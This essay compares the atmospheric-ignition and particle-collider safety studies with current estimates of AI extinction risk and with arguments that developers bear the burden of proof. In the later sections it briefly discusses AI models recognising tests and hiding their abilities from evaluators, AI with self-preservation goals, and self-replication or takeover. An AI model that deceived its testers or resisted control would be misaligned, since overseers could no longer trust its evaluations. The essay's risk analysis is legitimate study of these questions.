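# The atmospheric-ignition and particle-collider precedents in arguments about AI risk

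## The two physics cases and how they were judged safe

Atmospheric ignition and the collider disaster scenarios are the two best-known cases in which physicists asked whether their own work could destroy the Earth. Atmospheric ignition is runaway fusion of the nitrogen in the air, set off by the heat of an atomic bomb. Scientists in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, took up the question in 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945. The collider scenarios concern machines that collide beams of particles travelling at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that a collision might create a growing black hole or a strangelet (a lump of strange matter that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself), or cause a vacuum collapse, in which empty space changes to a different state. Physicists reviewed these fears before the Relativistic Heavy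 Ion Collider (RHIC) started up on Long Island in 2000, and again before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) did near Geneva in 2008. Each time they concluded that the disaster would not happen, and the experiment went ahead.

Both cases now come up regularly in arguments about artificial intelligence. Some of the people who build AI put the chance that it leads to human extinction, or something about as bad, at 10% or more, while the physicists discussed chances of a few in a million or far smaller. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, an essay from a group that researches the future of AI, lists both cases among five episodes in which scientists weighed a danger to the whole world. Short summaries tend to blur the differences between the physics studies. The ignition study compares an energy gain with an energy loss and contains no probability. The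 RHIC papers give upper bounds, which are values that a probability should not exceed if certain assumptions hold, not estimates of the probability itself. The LHC review argues from the survival of planets and stars and states its conclusion without a number.

### Teller's question

In 1941 Enrico Fermi suggested to Edward Teller that a fission bomb, which gets its energy by splitting heavy nuclei, might get hot enough to make light nuclei fuse. Teller, who spent the next decade pursuing a hydrogen bomb based on this idea, took it to a meeting that Robert Oppenheimer had called in Berkeley in July 1942. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski, Robert Serber and Felix Bloch among those present. If a fission bomb could ignite deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen, it might conceivably ignite other materials too. Teller asked about nitrogen, which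 makes up nearly four fifths of the air.

Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to discuss it with Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. In Compton's later account, as Nautilus retells it, the two men talked by a lake where nobody could overhear them, and they worried about the hydrogen in the oceans as well as the nitrogen in the air. Bethe did calculations on Teller's idea that same summer and concluded that it would not work. But according to AI Impacts, one of the scientists later complained that the risk "somehow got into a document that went to Washington", where every so often somebody noticed it and asked the scientists about it again.

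At Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that built the bomb, Teller gave the problem to Konopinski. The Physics Forums user undefined314 quotes a 1991 interview in which Bethe recalled that Konopinski and a colleague had shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible" in one or two papers that settled the question. The paper people now cite is *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, which the Institute of Physics of the Polish Academy of Sciences lists as Los Alamos report LA-602, from 1946. The Trinity test, the first explosion of an atomic bomb, took place in July 1945, so the people who approved it relied on earlier calculations.

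### Why the air would not burn

A fire spreads only if each patch of air it enters produces more energy than it loses, and Konopinski, Marvin and Teller framed their problem this way.

The gain comes from fusion. When two nitrogen nuclei collide hard enough to overcome their electric repulsion, they can merge and break up into fragments that carry more energy than the original pair. The fragments hit other nuclei and keep the air hot. The loss comes through the electrons, which in air this hot have come loose from their atoms and take up part of the nuclei's energy. Whenever an electron swerves past a nucleus, it gives off radiation called bremsstrahlung ("braking radiation"). Air is so transparent to this radiation that it escapes and carries the energy away. If the gain overtook the loss at some temperature, that would be the ignition temperature of the atmosphere.

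Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists overstated the danger wherever they were unsure. They treated every energetic collision between two nitrogen nuclei as a fusion, which meant a cross section (the target area one nucleus presents to another) of 2 barns, roughly the geometric size of the nuclei. They assumed that every fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the yield when two nitrogen nuclei turn into magnesium and helium, although other outcomes yield less. They also assumed that the fragments deposited all their energy where the fusion occurred, and that this energy went to the nuclei first, which leaves the electrons cooler than the nuclei and so reduces the energy lost as radiation.

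They also looked for other fuels. A bomb over the sea might throw up clouds of steam, which contains hydrogen, so they checked reactions between hydrogen and nitrogen and found that these could not add much. The neutrons and helium nuclei released by the first fusions could not add much either. Their measured cross sections for reacting with nitrogen peaked at about an eighth of a barn, compared with the 2 barns already used in the calculation.

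Even on these deliberately pessimistic assumptions, the air lost more energy to radiation than it gained at every temperature. The authors called the ratio of energy lost to energy gained the safety factor, and they found it disquieting that this ratio shrank as the air got hotter. It is very large at modest temperatures but falls to a minimum of about 1.6 near 10 MeV (they measured temperature as an energy; this one corresponds to roughly 100 billion degrees, thousands of times hotter than the centre of the Sun).

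To ignite the atmosphere, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius to that point. A helium nucleus from the fusion reaction travels about that far through air before it stops, so in a much smaller ball these nuclei would escape and carry the heat away. The ball would hold some 4×10³¹ nuclei, and heating it would take more than a million kilograms of uranium or plutonium, with every atom split and all of the energy going into the air. The paper estimates that at most about 1% of a fission bomb's energy would be available to heat the air. The Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. The paper also considers a variant in which the nitrogen turns into carbon and oxygen. These heavier fragments stop within about 7 metres, so a far smaller ball would be enough, but the reaction releases less energy, and the losses to radiation exceed it by a wider margin.

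Hydrogen bombs, which did not exist yet, worried the physicists more than fission bombs, because burning deuterium loses less of its energy as radiation inside the bomb. They had a further argument that even hydrogen bombs of more than 1,000 cubic metres would not ignite the atmosphere. In a large fireball, radiation collides with hot electrons on its way out and takes energy from them, the reverse of the scattering effect for which Compton had won his Nobel Prize. The electrons therefore lose even more energy, and this effect grows with the size of the fireball, so it would stop the reaction after the fire had travelled a small fraction of the atmosphere's depth.

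The abstract, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints in part, says that no self-propagating reaction "is likely to be started" and that a chain reaction in air is impossible once the scattering effect is taken into account. The last page is more guarded. The authors grant a distant possibility that the air could burn in a less simple way than the one they modelled, and add that even a fire that died within a few hundred metres might do worldwide harm through shock and radioactive contamination. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect ignition, but that the argument was complicated and had a poor experimental basis, which "makes further work on the subject highly desirable".

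The factor of 1.6 applies to a temperature that no bomb could produce in enough air, and it assumes a fusion rate that the physicists deliberately set high, so it does not mean that the world escaped by that margin. It also cannot be converted into odds, because the remaining uncertainty was about whether the physicists understood the process correctly, and they put no figure on that.

By then the question was public. The Navy planned to set off a bomb under water in 1946, and Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics who worked on high pressures, worried that it might start a fusion reaction in the sea. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Bethe (1946) called the public concern about air and water "very well taken" and set out to answer it in detail.

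### Three in a million

In 1959 the magazine *The American Weekly* published an interview with Compton by the novelist Pearl Buck. She reported that he had decided in advance to stop if the calculated chance of the explosion vaporising the Earth was more than about three in a million. "Calculation proved the figures slightly less", she wrote, and the project continued. Compton told her that it would have been better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. His limit is the famous Compton figure, which some later writers have misquoted as one in three million.

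The physicist H.C. Dudley revived Buck's interview with Compton in the *Bulletin* in November 1975, and Bethe replied that there was "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere (quoted in Horgan, *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*). He also rejected the reported probability of slightly less than three in a million: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Buck, he said, had "completely misunderstood" Compton (quoted in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*).

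Bethe knew the calculation far better than Buck did, and nothing in the 1946 report could yield a figure like hers. However, AI Impacts notes that Compton lived until 1962 and never disputed the article, and infers that he probably did accept such a limit. His silence is weak evidence for this. The two accounts are also partly compatible, since Compton could have set himself a limit in 1942, before anyone had done the calculation, and Bethe could still be right that the calculation never produced a probability. Buck's claim that the result was "slightly less" than the limit is hard to defend.

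### The alarm over RHIC

In July 1999 *Scientific American* printed a letter from Walter Wagner about black holes at Brookhaven, the laboratory on Long Island where RHIC was nearly ready to collide gold nuclei. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that black holes were not credible, but added that strangelets were "a speculative but quite respectable possibility" (quoted in *The Black Hole Case*, 2009). He compared them to ice-nine, a fictional substance that freezes an ocean on contact. Wilczek called an actual disaster "not plausible", but a newspaper article followed. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) describes the article as not inflammatory and says it contained nothing that physicists had not already discussed in print. By the end of the month Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, had asked four physicists for a report: Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe,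 Jack Sandweiss and Wilczek himself.

In the revised journal version of *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues address black holes briefly. They imagine all the energy of a collision squeezed into the smallest volume that the colliding nuclei could define, and find that the resulting gravity would be too weak to form a black hole by a factor of 10²².

The argument that RHIC would not trigger a vacuum collapse relies on cosmic rays, which are nuclei that travel through space, some at far higher energies than any machine can reach. They have been colliding with things for billions of years. If nature has already produced N collisions of a certain kind without disaster, the chance of disaster per collision is unlikely to be much more than one in N, so a machine that will make n such collisions runs a risk of at most about n/N. Piet Hut and Martin Rees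 did the count in 1983. About 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC's energies have taken place in the part of the universe from which a collapsing vacuum, spreading at the speed of light, would have reached us by now. RHIC would make about 2×10¹¹ collisions in ten years, which gives a bound of 2×10⁻³⁶ for iron. RHIC collides gold, which is much rarer among cosmic rays, so the bound that applies is 2×10⁻²⁶, which is still extremely small.

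In a footnote, AI Impacts raises an objection to this use of the argument. Observers can exist only where the vacuum has not collapsed, so our survival may be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The objection has much less force against the strangelet argument, which relies on the survival of bodies we could watch being destroyed, such as the Moon or a distant star.

### Strangelets and the gap in the argument

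Strangelets took up most of the review. Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, and strange matter would contain a third, heavier kind in about equal numbers. Jaffe and colleagues write that a strangelet could be dangerous only if four things were true. Strange matter has to be stable in bulk without outside pressure. Very small lumps of it have to last at least long enough to come to rest in matter. A heavy-ion collision has to be able to make one. Finally, the lump has to carry negative charge so that it pulls in nuclei and grows, since a positively charged lump would gather a cloud of electrons and behave like an ordinary atom.

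They thought each condition unlikely, especially the last two. A collision between gold nuclei is very hot, while a strangelet would be cold and loosely bound, so making one would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. Experiments at lower energies show how quickly the yield drops as particles clump into larger nuclei. By extending that trend, they estimated the chance that RHIC would ever make a typical dangerous strangelet at about 2×10⁻³⁵, using assumptions they considered generous. This figure is an estimate from a model rather than a bound from observation.

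The observational evidence came from the Moon, which has iron in its soil and no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays. Iron nuclei among the cosmic rays have struck that iron about 10²⁸ times at the energies of Brookhaven's older accelerator, the AGS, without turning the Moon into strange matter.

The difficulty is that the products of the two kinds of collision can move at very different speeds. In a collider, two beams meet head-on with equal energy, so whatever they produce may be almost at rest in the laboratory. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, which is at rest, the debris keeps moving forward at nearly the speed of light. A strangelet moving that fast would hit nuclei in the lunar soil and break up before it could slow down and grow. So the Moon could survive any number of such collisions even if the same strangelet, produced at low speed at RHIC, would be deadly.

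In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999), Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, working at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, started from this gap. They assumed the worst case, in which collisions make strangelets only at rest relative to the colliding pair, and looked for natural collisions like those at RHIC. They found them in interstellar space, where cosmic rays occasionally collide head-on. Such collisions are rare because two heavy nuclei of nearly equal energy must meet from nearly opposite directions, but many should have occurred across a galaxy over ten billion years.

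A strangelet from such a collision would drift slowly, come to rest in the thin gas and end up inside a star when the gas collapsed. It would then consume the star, causing an outburst like a supernova or larger. By this estimate, if p is the chance that one collision makes a slow strangelet, the average star would contain about 10¹⁶ × p strangelets. A typical galaxy has fewer than five supernovae in a thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed a new kind that increased the total by half, so p must be below 10⁻¹⁹, or one in ten billion billion.

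At 2×10¹⁰ collisions a year, RHIC could then run safely for 500 million years. On the most pessimistic assumption, that a strangelet needs far longer than the age of the galaxy to consume a star, the figure drops to 5 million years. Jaffe and colleagues calculated the bound usually quoted from this paper, 2 in 100 million, which does not appear in it. They multiplied 10⁻¹⁹ by RHIC's ten-year total of collisions. Their own bounds from the Moon vary enormously with the assumptions.

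| Disaster and evidence | Assumption | Upper bound over RHIC's ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum collapse, all past collisions | Iron is as good a trigger as gold | 2×10⁻³⁶ |
| Vacuum collapse, all past collisions | Only gold counts | 2×10⁻²⁶ |
| Strangelet, survival of the Moon | Iron on iron, AGS energies | 2×10⁻¹¹ |
| Strangelet, survival of the Moon | Gold on iron, AGS energies | 2×10⁻⁶ |
| Strangelet, survival of the Moon | Iron on iron, RHIC energies | 10⁻⁵ |
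| Strangelet, survival of the Moon | Gold on iron, RHIC energies | 1 (no limit) |
| Strangelet, survival of stars | Gold only, RHIC energies, made at rest | 2×10⁻⁸ |
| Strangelet, survival of stars | Iron counts, and so do AGS energies | 10⁻²¹ |

All four lunar rows already assume that some strangelets come out slowly enough to survive in the soil. If collisions make them only at rest relative to the colliding pair, the Moon gives no limit. The stellar argument also has a gap, which Kent (2000) discusses in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*. A strangelet might last longer than a ten-millionth of a second, enough to stop and start growing at Brookhaven, and still decay long before any gas cloud became a star. Jaffe and colleagues concede this, and write that if every worst case is allowed together, there is "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit".

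They did not think this mattered much, because choosing odd assumptions to defeat a bound does not make a strangelet more likely. Their confidence rested on the theory, where several independent arguments would all have to fail for the collider to be dangerous. Dar and colleagues, by contrast, distrusted the theory of strange matter and wanted an argument based on astronomical observations. Even so, they admitted that a sufficiently contrived hypothesis could get around any argument. For instance, a strangelet might stop growing at about the mass of the Earth, though this would require the underlying constants to be tuned to about one part in 10⁴⁹. The revised RHIC review does not specify how small a bound would be acceptable. Neither paper found a reason to delay the collider.

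### The Large Hadron Collider

The LHC revived concern about black holes. In 1999, making them in a collider had seemed far out of reach, but theorists then explored the idea that space has extra dimensions, too small to notice, in which gravity becomes strong at short distances. If this is right, the LHC might make microscopic black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a critical account, traces how the safety argument changed in response. A CERN group reported in 2003 that such black holes would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, the process by which quantum theory predicts that black holes lose mass. But nobody has observed Hawking radiation, and a few physicists had questioned whether it always occurs. CERN commissioned a further review.

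*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), written by five physicists, four of them from CERN's theory division, starts with a count of cosmic-ray collisions. A cosmic ray with an energy of 10¹⁷ electronvolts that hits a stationary proton matches the energy of an LHC collision, and more than 3×10²² of these cosmic rays have struck the Earth. That is equivalent to about a hundred thousand complete LHC programmes. The equivalent figure is about a billion programmes for the Sun and some 10³¹ for the visible universe. For strangelets, the paper could now use results from RHIC. Collisions there had behaved like a furnace at about 1.6 trillion degrees, as the earlier review had assumed. The LHC would be at least as hot, with its nuclear matter spread thinner, so a strangelet would be even harder to make.

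The difference in speed, however, affects black holes as well as strangelets. A black hole from a cosmic ray would race through the Earth, while one from the LHC might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. Giddings and Mangano (2008) examined this in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, the technical study behind the review, which Mangano also co-wrote. They assumed that the standard answer is wrong and black holes do not evaporate, then worked out what would follow.

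Most black holes from such collisions would start out with an electric charge, and physicists understand well how charged particles slow down in matter. The Earth would stop the lighter ones and the Sun would stop the rest. Both have survived for billions of years, which rules out danger from charged black holes. A neutral black hole would interact only through gravity, so it would meet about one particle while crossing the Earth, and even the Sun would not stop it. No known theory predicts a black hole that loses its charge without also evaporating, but Giddings and Mangano allowed for one anyway.

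What happens next depends on how far the extra dimensions reach. Gravity is much stronger than Newton's law allows within a certain distance, and ordinary and very weak beyond it. If that distance is below about 200 ångströms (an atom is an ångström or two across), the strong pull ends while the black hole is still tiny. Even growing as fast as physics allows, the black hole would take longer than the Sun's remaining lifetime to do any damage. If the distance is larger, a trapped black hole could consume the Earth much sooner, in some versions within tens of thousands of years.

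For those cases they used white dwarfs, the dense remains of stars like the Sun, which can stop a fast neutral black hole. Cosmic rays would have made black holes on them too. These would have lodged inside and destroyed a heavy white dwarf within about 80 million years even at the slowest growth the physics permits, or within thousands of years in the more extreme versions. Astronomers see white dwarfs more than a billion years old, which excludes any distance above about 15 ångströms. The slow-growth argument covers everything up to 200 ångströms, so the two ranges overlap and leave no dangerous case.

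Neutron stars, which are denser still, provide a second check. Their magnetic fields interfere with incoming cosmic rays, so Giddings and Mangano looked at neutron stars that orbit a companion. Cosmic rays hitting the companion would make neutral black holes, and some of these would travel into the neutron star, whose magnetic field could not stop them. They were slightly less confident in this argument. It could fail if the most energetic cosmic rays were nearly all heavy nuclei and if neutrinos from space, which could also make black holes, were absent or behaved unexpectedly.

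They found "no risk of any significance whatsoever", relying on successive layers of protection without multiplying them into a probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* reports that just before the start-up they answered some, but not all, of the objections raised by another physicist, Rainer Plaga. It also quotes John Ellis, the first author of the safety review, who told *Physics World* in 2010 that the outcome of these reviews had been a "foregone conclusion".

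## The case that the precedents condemn frontier AI development

Some critics of AI companies use the physics cases to argue that developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, are running a risk that physicists would have refused. The argument goes like this:

1. Physicists who asked whether their work could destroy the world were willing to go ahead only if the chance was minute.
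2. The people who build AI put the chance that it destroys humanity at a per cent or more.
3. Nothing about AI justifies a laxer standard.
4. Frontier AI development should therefore stop, or slow down, until developers show that the risk is small.

The claim about physicists usually rests on the three-in-a-million figure that Buck attributed to Compton. Buck's report is weak evidence, but the argument doesn't need it. Bethe thought the bomb was safe because ignition was impossible, which is a stricter standard than a three-in-a-million chance. The physicists who reviewed RHIC set no limit on acceptable risk, but it is hard to imagine them defending a collider they thought had a one-in-ten chance of destroying the planet.

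The claim about AI developers needs more care, because the well-known numbers refer to different things.

### What developers and researchers have said

People in the industry call someone's stated probability of an AI catastrophe their P(doom), but they disagree about what "doom" means. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humans losing control of society. Few specify the period their estimate covers.

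| Speaker | Date | Stated chance | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | July 2023 | 10% or 20% | AI "will go wrong" | None |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None |
| Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models | By September 2025 | Up to 20% | "Doom", undefined | None |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | September 2026 | About 10% | Human extinction | None reported |
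| Yoshua Bengio, AI pioneer | October 2025 | No number | A threat to humanity, up to extinction | None |
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Next decade |
| AI researchers, median answer to a survey | 2022 | 5% to 10% | Extinction or something similarly bad | None |
| Two self-described AI optimists | By 2023 | About 1% | Catastrophic AI takeover | None |
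| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | Reported September 2026 | No number | "Doom", undefined | None |

Critics quote Amodei's figures more than anyone else's, but neither figure is clearly about extinction. In an interview with Fortune (2023), he guessed that things would go really well, with a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that they would not. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that when an interviewer asked for his P(doom) on stage two years later, he said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". Those two numbers add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a middling future, so either "badly" includes many outcomes short of extinction or he was speaking loosely.

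The same Axios report says Musk has put his P(doom) as high as 20% but does not quote him giving the number. It does quote him saying in July 2025 that he thought AI would most likely be good, and that if it was not, he would at least like to be alive to see it.

Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risk, has for some time given a range of 10% to 20%, but reports differ on what it measures. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes it as the chance that AI causes human extinction, while Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, describes it as the chance of an AI-driven "catastrophe", which could be much milder. Hinton's latest statement is clearer, since he told the BBC that 10% was not an unreasonable estimate for extinction, as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human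 extinction warning*.

In the OECD's *AI Pioneer Yoshua Bengio Warns of Existential Risk from Advanced AI* (2025), Bengio warns that AI systems far more intelligent than humans could threaten humanity's existence if they have self-preservation goals, but he gives no probability.

The survey result is a range because, as AI Impacts explains, the median changed with the wording of the question. The response rate was 17%, and only about 150 people answered each version of the question about extinction. Oddly, the narrower version, which asked about catastrophe through humans losing control of AI, got the higher median (10% against 5%), though different people answered it. The answers show that worry about extinction extends well beyond a few famous people, but they are too rough to support an argument that depends on the difference between 5% and 10%.

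At the low end, LeCun considers any number a wild guess, and Axios quotes him as calling doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". That comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, since few people would put the chance of nuclear war anywhere near as low as three in a million. At the high end, the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of doom at 99.99%.

So the claim that AI developers put the chance of destroying humanity at 1 per cent or more is true of some of them. Hubinger's is the only number in the table given for both a definite event and a definite period.

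### Coxon and Hubinger

Hubinger gave his figure in response to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Coxon quit on 8 September 2026 with a post on X that accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving superintelligence. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not claim it was fake. He thought researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone. According to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*, he wanted a coordinated slowdown and suggested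 that it might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

Within a day, Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was right. Hubinger works on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reports that Samuel Marks, who also leads safety research at Anthropic, added that more senior employees tended to be more concerned.

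Retellings soon misstated Hubinger's estimate. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, gives it as a more than 10% chance that AI destroys humanity by 2030, but Hubinger's decade runs to 2036. The earlier date came from Coxon, who had written that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but gave no odds. The AI newsletter Interconnects, though sceptical of such estimates, credited Hubinger with being clear about what he meant in a debate where people use "existential risk" to mean very different things.

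Critics called the posts marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public and a frightening product may look like a powerful one. Coxon answered that he had left two months before any of his equity vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That answer does not apply to Hubinger, who still works at the company, but admitting that one's employer has no plan to control its product would be unlikely to help sell shares. Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views, but the size of the audience is no evidence either way. Lichtenberg points out that Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew about 6 million, and that a warning can spread whether or not it is true.

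These statements strengthen the argument from the precedents because of who made them. In the ignition case, the alarm faded with further study, and Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, concluded that the disaster was impossible. Hubinger, whose job at Anthropic is roughly the closest equivalent, has studied the risk for years and still puts the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10%. Axios compares this to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that the company does not know how to make it safe.

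In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that AI developers who believe they may be building a weapon of mass destruction, and keep building it, are behaving outrageously even if they are wrong about the danger. He himself doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent or threaten humanity's existence on their own. Newport does not mention the ignition story, but his reasoning fits it well. If Compton had believed there was a one-in-ten chance of igniting the atmosphere and gone ahead, the fact that air cannot burn would not have excused him.

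However, this is a judgement about the developers' conduct. Whether governments should stop them depends on how dangerous the technology is, and Newport largely disagrees with the people he condemns about that. He would halt agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few safety checks, which is a much narrower target than frontier AI.

### Häggström and the burden of proof

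The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström makes the most developed version of the argument in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). He starts with a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. He then compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, deciding whether to release GPT-5. Häggström sees three differences: nobody has a reliable probability for the AI catastrophe, the possible gains and losses from AI are both vastly greater, and the driver at least asks his passengers. He thinks all three give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has.

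Häggström sees the Trinity test as the one striking predecessor. He compares the last sentence of the ignition report, in which Konopinski, Marvin and Teller call further work "highly desirable", with a passage from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 probably could not yet replicate itself and gather resources without human help, but added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". Häggström writes that in both cases the people in charge had a reassuring but inconclusive answer and went ahead.

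The resemblance is partly a matter of phrasing, since scientists call for further research in all sorts of papers. The report also came out after the Trinity test, so nobody could have read its last sentence before approving the test.

The comparison still holds, and if anything Häggström could have pressed it harder. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had a full calculation on deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still wanted more work, while OpenAI had only some tests of what one model could do. But OpenAI's remaining doubt was about a much smaller event. A self-sustaining fire in the air would itself have been the disaster, whereas a program that can copy itself is only one of many steps towards the disasters Häggström fears.

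Häggström's main conclusion is that the onus is on developers to show convincingly, before they deploy a system, that the risk is small. He judges the current risk from AI to be well into double-digit percentages, but accepts that others may contest this. Putting the onus on developers makes the argument much less dependent on anyone's P(doom). A critic needs to show only that developers have not shown the risk to be tiny, and developers who themselves put it at 10% or more cannot claim to have done so.

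Jason Matheny drew a milder lesson from Trinity when he directed Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In remarks on the center's website, he urged careful risk assessment before people use new technologies in highly consequential ways, such as AI in missile warning. He believed that the physicists had done their calculations only after the test, although Bethe had done his in 1942. Matheny's lesson doesn't cover what should happen if the assessment is inconclusive, whereas Häggström holds that the developer must then wait.

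Häggström also doubts that developers could meet the burden with their current methods. They test each model before release for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to make weapons. But no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and users kept discovering new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release. A capable enough model might also recognise a test and hide what it can do. The results are therefore trustworthy only if the model is not inclined to deceive its testers, which is part of what the tests are supposed to find out. Häggström calls the procedure circular and, strictly speaking, useless.

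Calling the tests "useless" goes too far. Ordinary tests can be used on a model too weak to deceive anyone, and Häggström grants that the approach has seemed to work so far. But the tests become less reliable as models become more capable, and the most capable ones matter most. The physicists did not have this problem, because nitrogen behaves the same whether or not anyone is measuring it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long advocated halting this research, draws a similar contrast. He has written on X that the makers of the first nuclear weapons could predict both the result they wanted and each step toward it, and that the makers of human-level AI have nothing close to that mastery. If he is right, the third premise of the argument should be stronger, because poorer understanding would call for a stricter standard than the physicists used, or at least a wider margin of safety.

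### How far the odds exceed the limits

Ten per cent is about 33,000 times Compton's reported limit of three in a million, and even the optimists' 1% is more than 3,000 times that limit. In 2023, AI Impacts widened the comparison by collecting every limit it could find that scientists had proposed or accepted for extinction risk.

| Source of the limit | Highest acceptable chance | How many times larger 10% is |
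|---|---|---|
| Scott Aaronson, for AI | 2% | 5 |
| Arthur Compton, for atmospheric ignition, as Buck reported it | 3×10⁻⁶ | 33,000 |
| Dar and colleagues, for RHIC | 2×10⁻⁸ | 5 million |
| Adrian Kent, counting only people now alive | 10⁻¹⁵ a year | 10 trillion |
| Adrian Kent, counting future generations | 10⁻²² a year | 10²⁰ |

Kent's limits are annual, so the last column compares them with Hubinger's 10% spread over a decade, or about 1% a year.

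All these limits are below the 5% to 10% that the median researcher gave in the 2022 survey, most of them by many orders of magnitude. AI Impacts stresses that even Compton's limit was lower, though he had reason to think that stopping might let the Nazis rule the world.

The list mixes different kinds of figures. Dar and colleagues calculated their bound and then called it safe, without having said beforehand what risk would be too high to proceed. Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, was stating his Faust parameter, the highest chance of extinction he would accept in return for AI's benefits. His is the only limit on the list that concerns AI, and it is more than 6,000 times looser than Compton's, which counts against the claim that nothing about AI justifies a laxer standard.

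The gap is so large that the argument is hard to rebut by doubting the odds. A sceptic might give the people who say 10% only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, and assume that otherwise there is no danger. The overall chance of catastrophe would still be one in 10,000, which is 33 times Compton's limit. To get below the limit, the sceptic must be more than 99.99% sure that Hubinger, Hinton and the others are wrong.

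One in 10,000 is also the lowest probability in *Forestalling atmospheric ignition*, an online thought experiment that puts the reader in the place of a senior Manhattan Project scientist in April 1945. The highest is near certainty. One respondent would try to convince the physicists, then the generals, then the politicians at every level of risk, because none of the probabilities "have enough nines" for comfort. Another pointed out that the real scientists had evidence that put the risk many orders of magnitude below one in 10,000.

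That reply points to a weakness in reasoning from a small chance that the worriers are right, which is that the same reasoning would apply equally to any disaster that a few qualified people took seriously, including the collider scenarios. Physicists answered the collider worry with arguments strong enough that other physicists no longer thought it had even a 1 in 33,000 chance of being right. AI developers could try to do the same, but AI Impacts notes that they have no agreed method for calculating the risk and no strong theory of intelligence to base one on.

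Cases where scientists could not calculate a risk are therefore relevant too, and AI Impacts describes one that is a better precedent for stopping than either of the physics cases. In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared that they would create new diseases. In 1974 a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg, who had put off such an experiment, asked for a halt to certain kinds of work. Biologists disagreed about the danger but kept to the halt. The following year a conference at Asilomar in California allowed most of the research to resume under strict guidelines and ruled out the most dangerous experiments. The guidelines were loosened over the years as the work proved mostly safe. Berg said in 2007 that the scientists had overestimated the risks, but that with no data to go on "it was sensible to choose the prudent approach".

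In 2023 AI researchers including Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, and Bengio signed an open letter calling for a similar moratorium on frontier AI because its effects were so uncertain, but no moratorium followed. Pausing was easier for the biologists because they were a fairly small community, were asked to give up only some experiments, and could hope to learn more within a year or two.

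### One company's share of the risk

Compton's limit applied to one explosion by one project. Most of the stated AI odds cover everything that every developer might build, over many years or with no end date. Hubinger said that the risk from existing models was "low", according to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026). He worries that AI may soon develop and improve itself until it threatens humanity. A critic who mistakes his 10% for the chance that Anthropic's next model kills everyone is comparing the danger of a whole technology with the danger of a single test.

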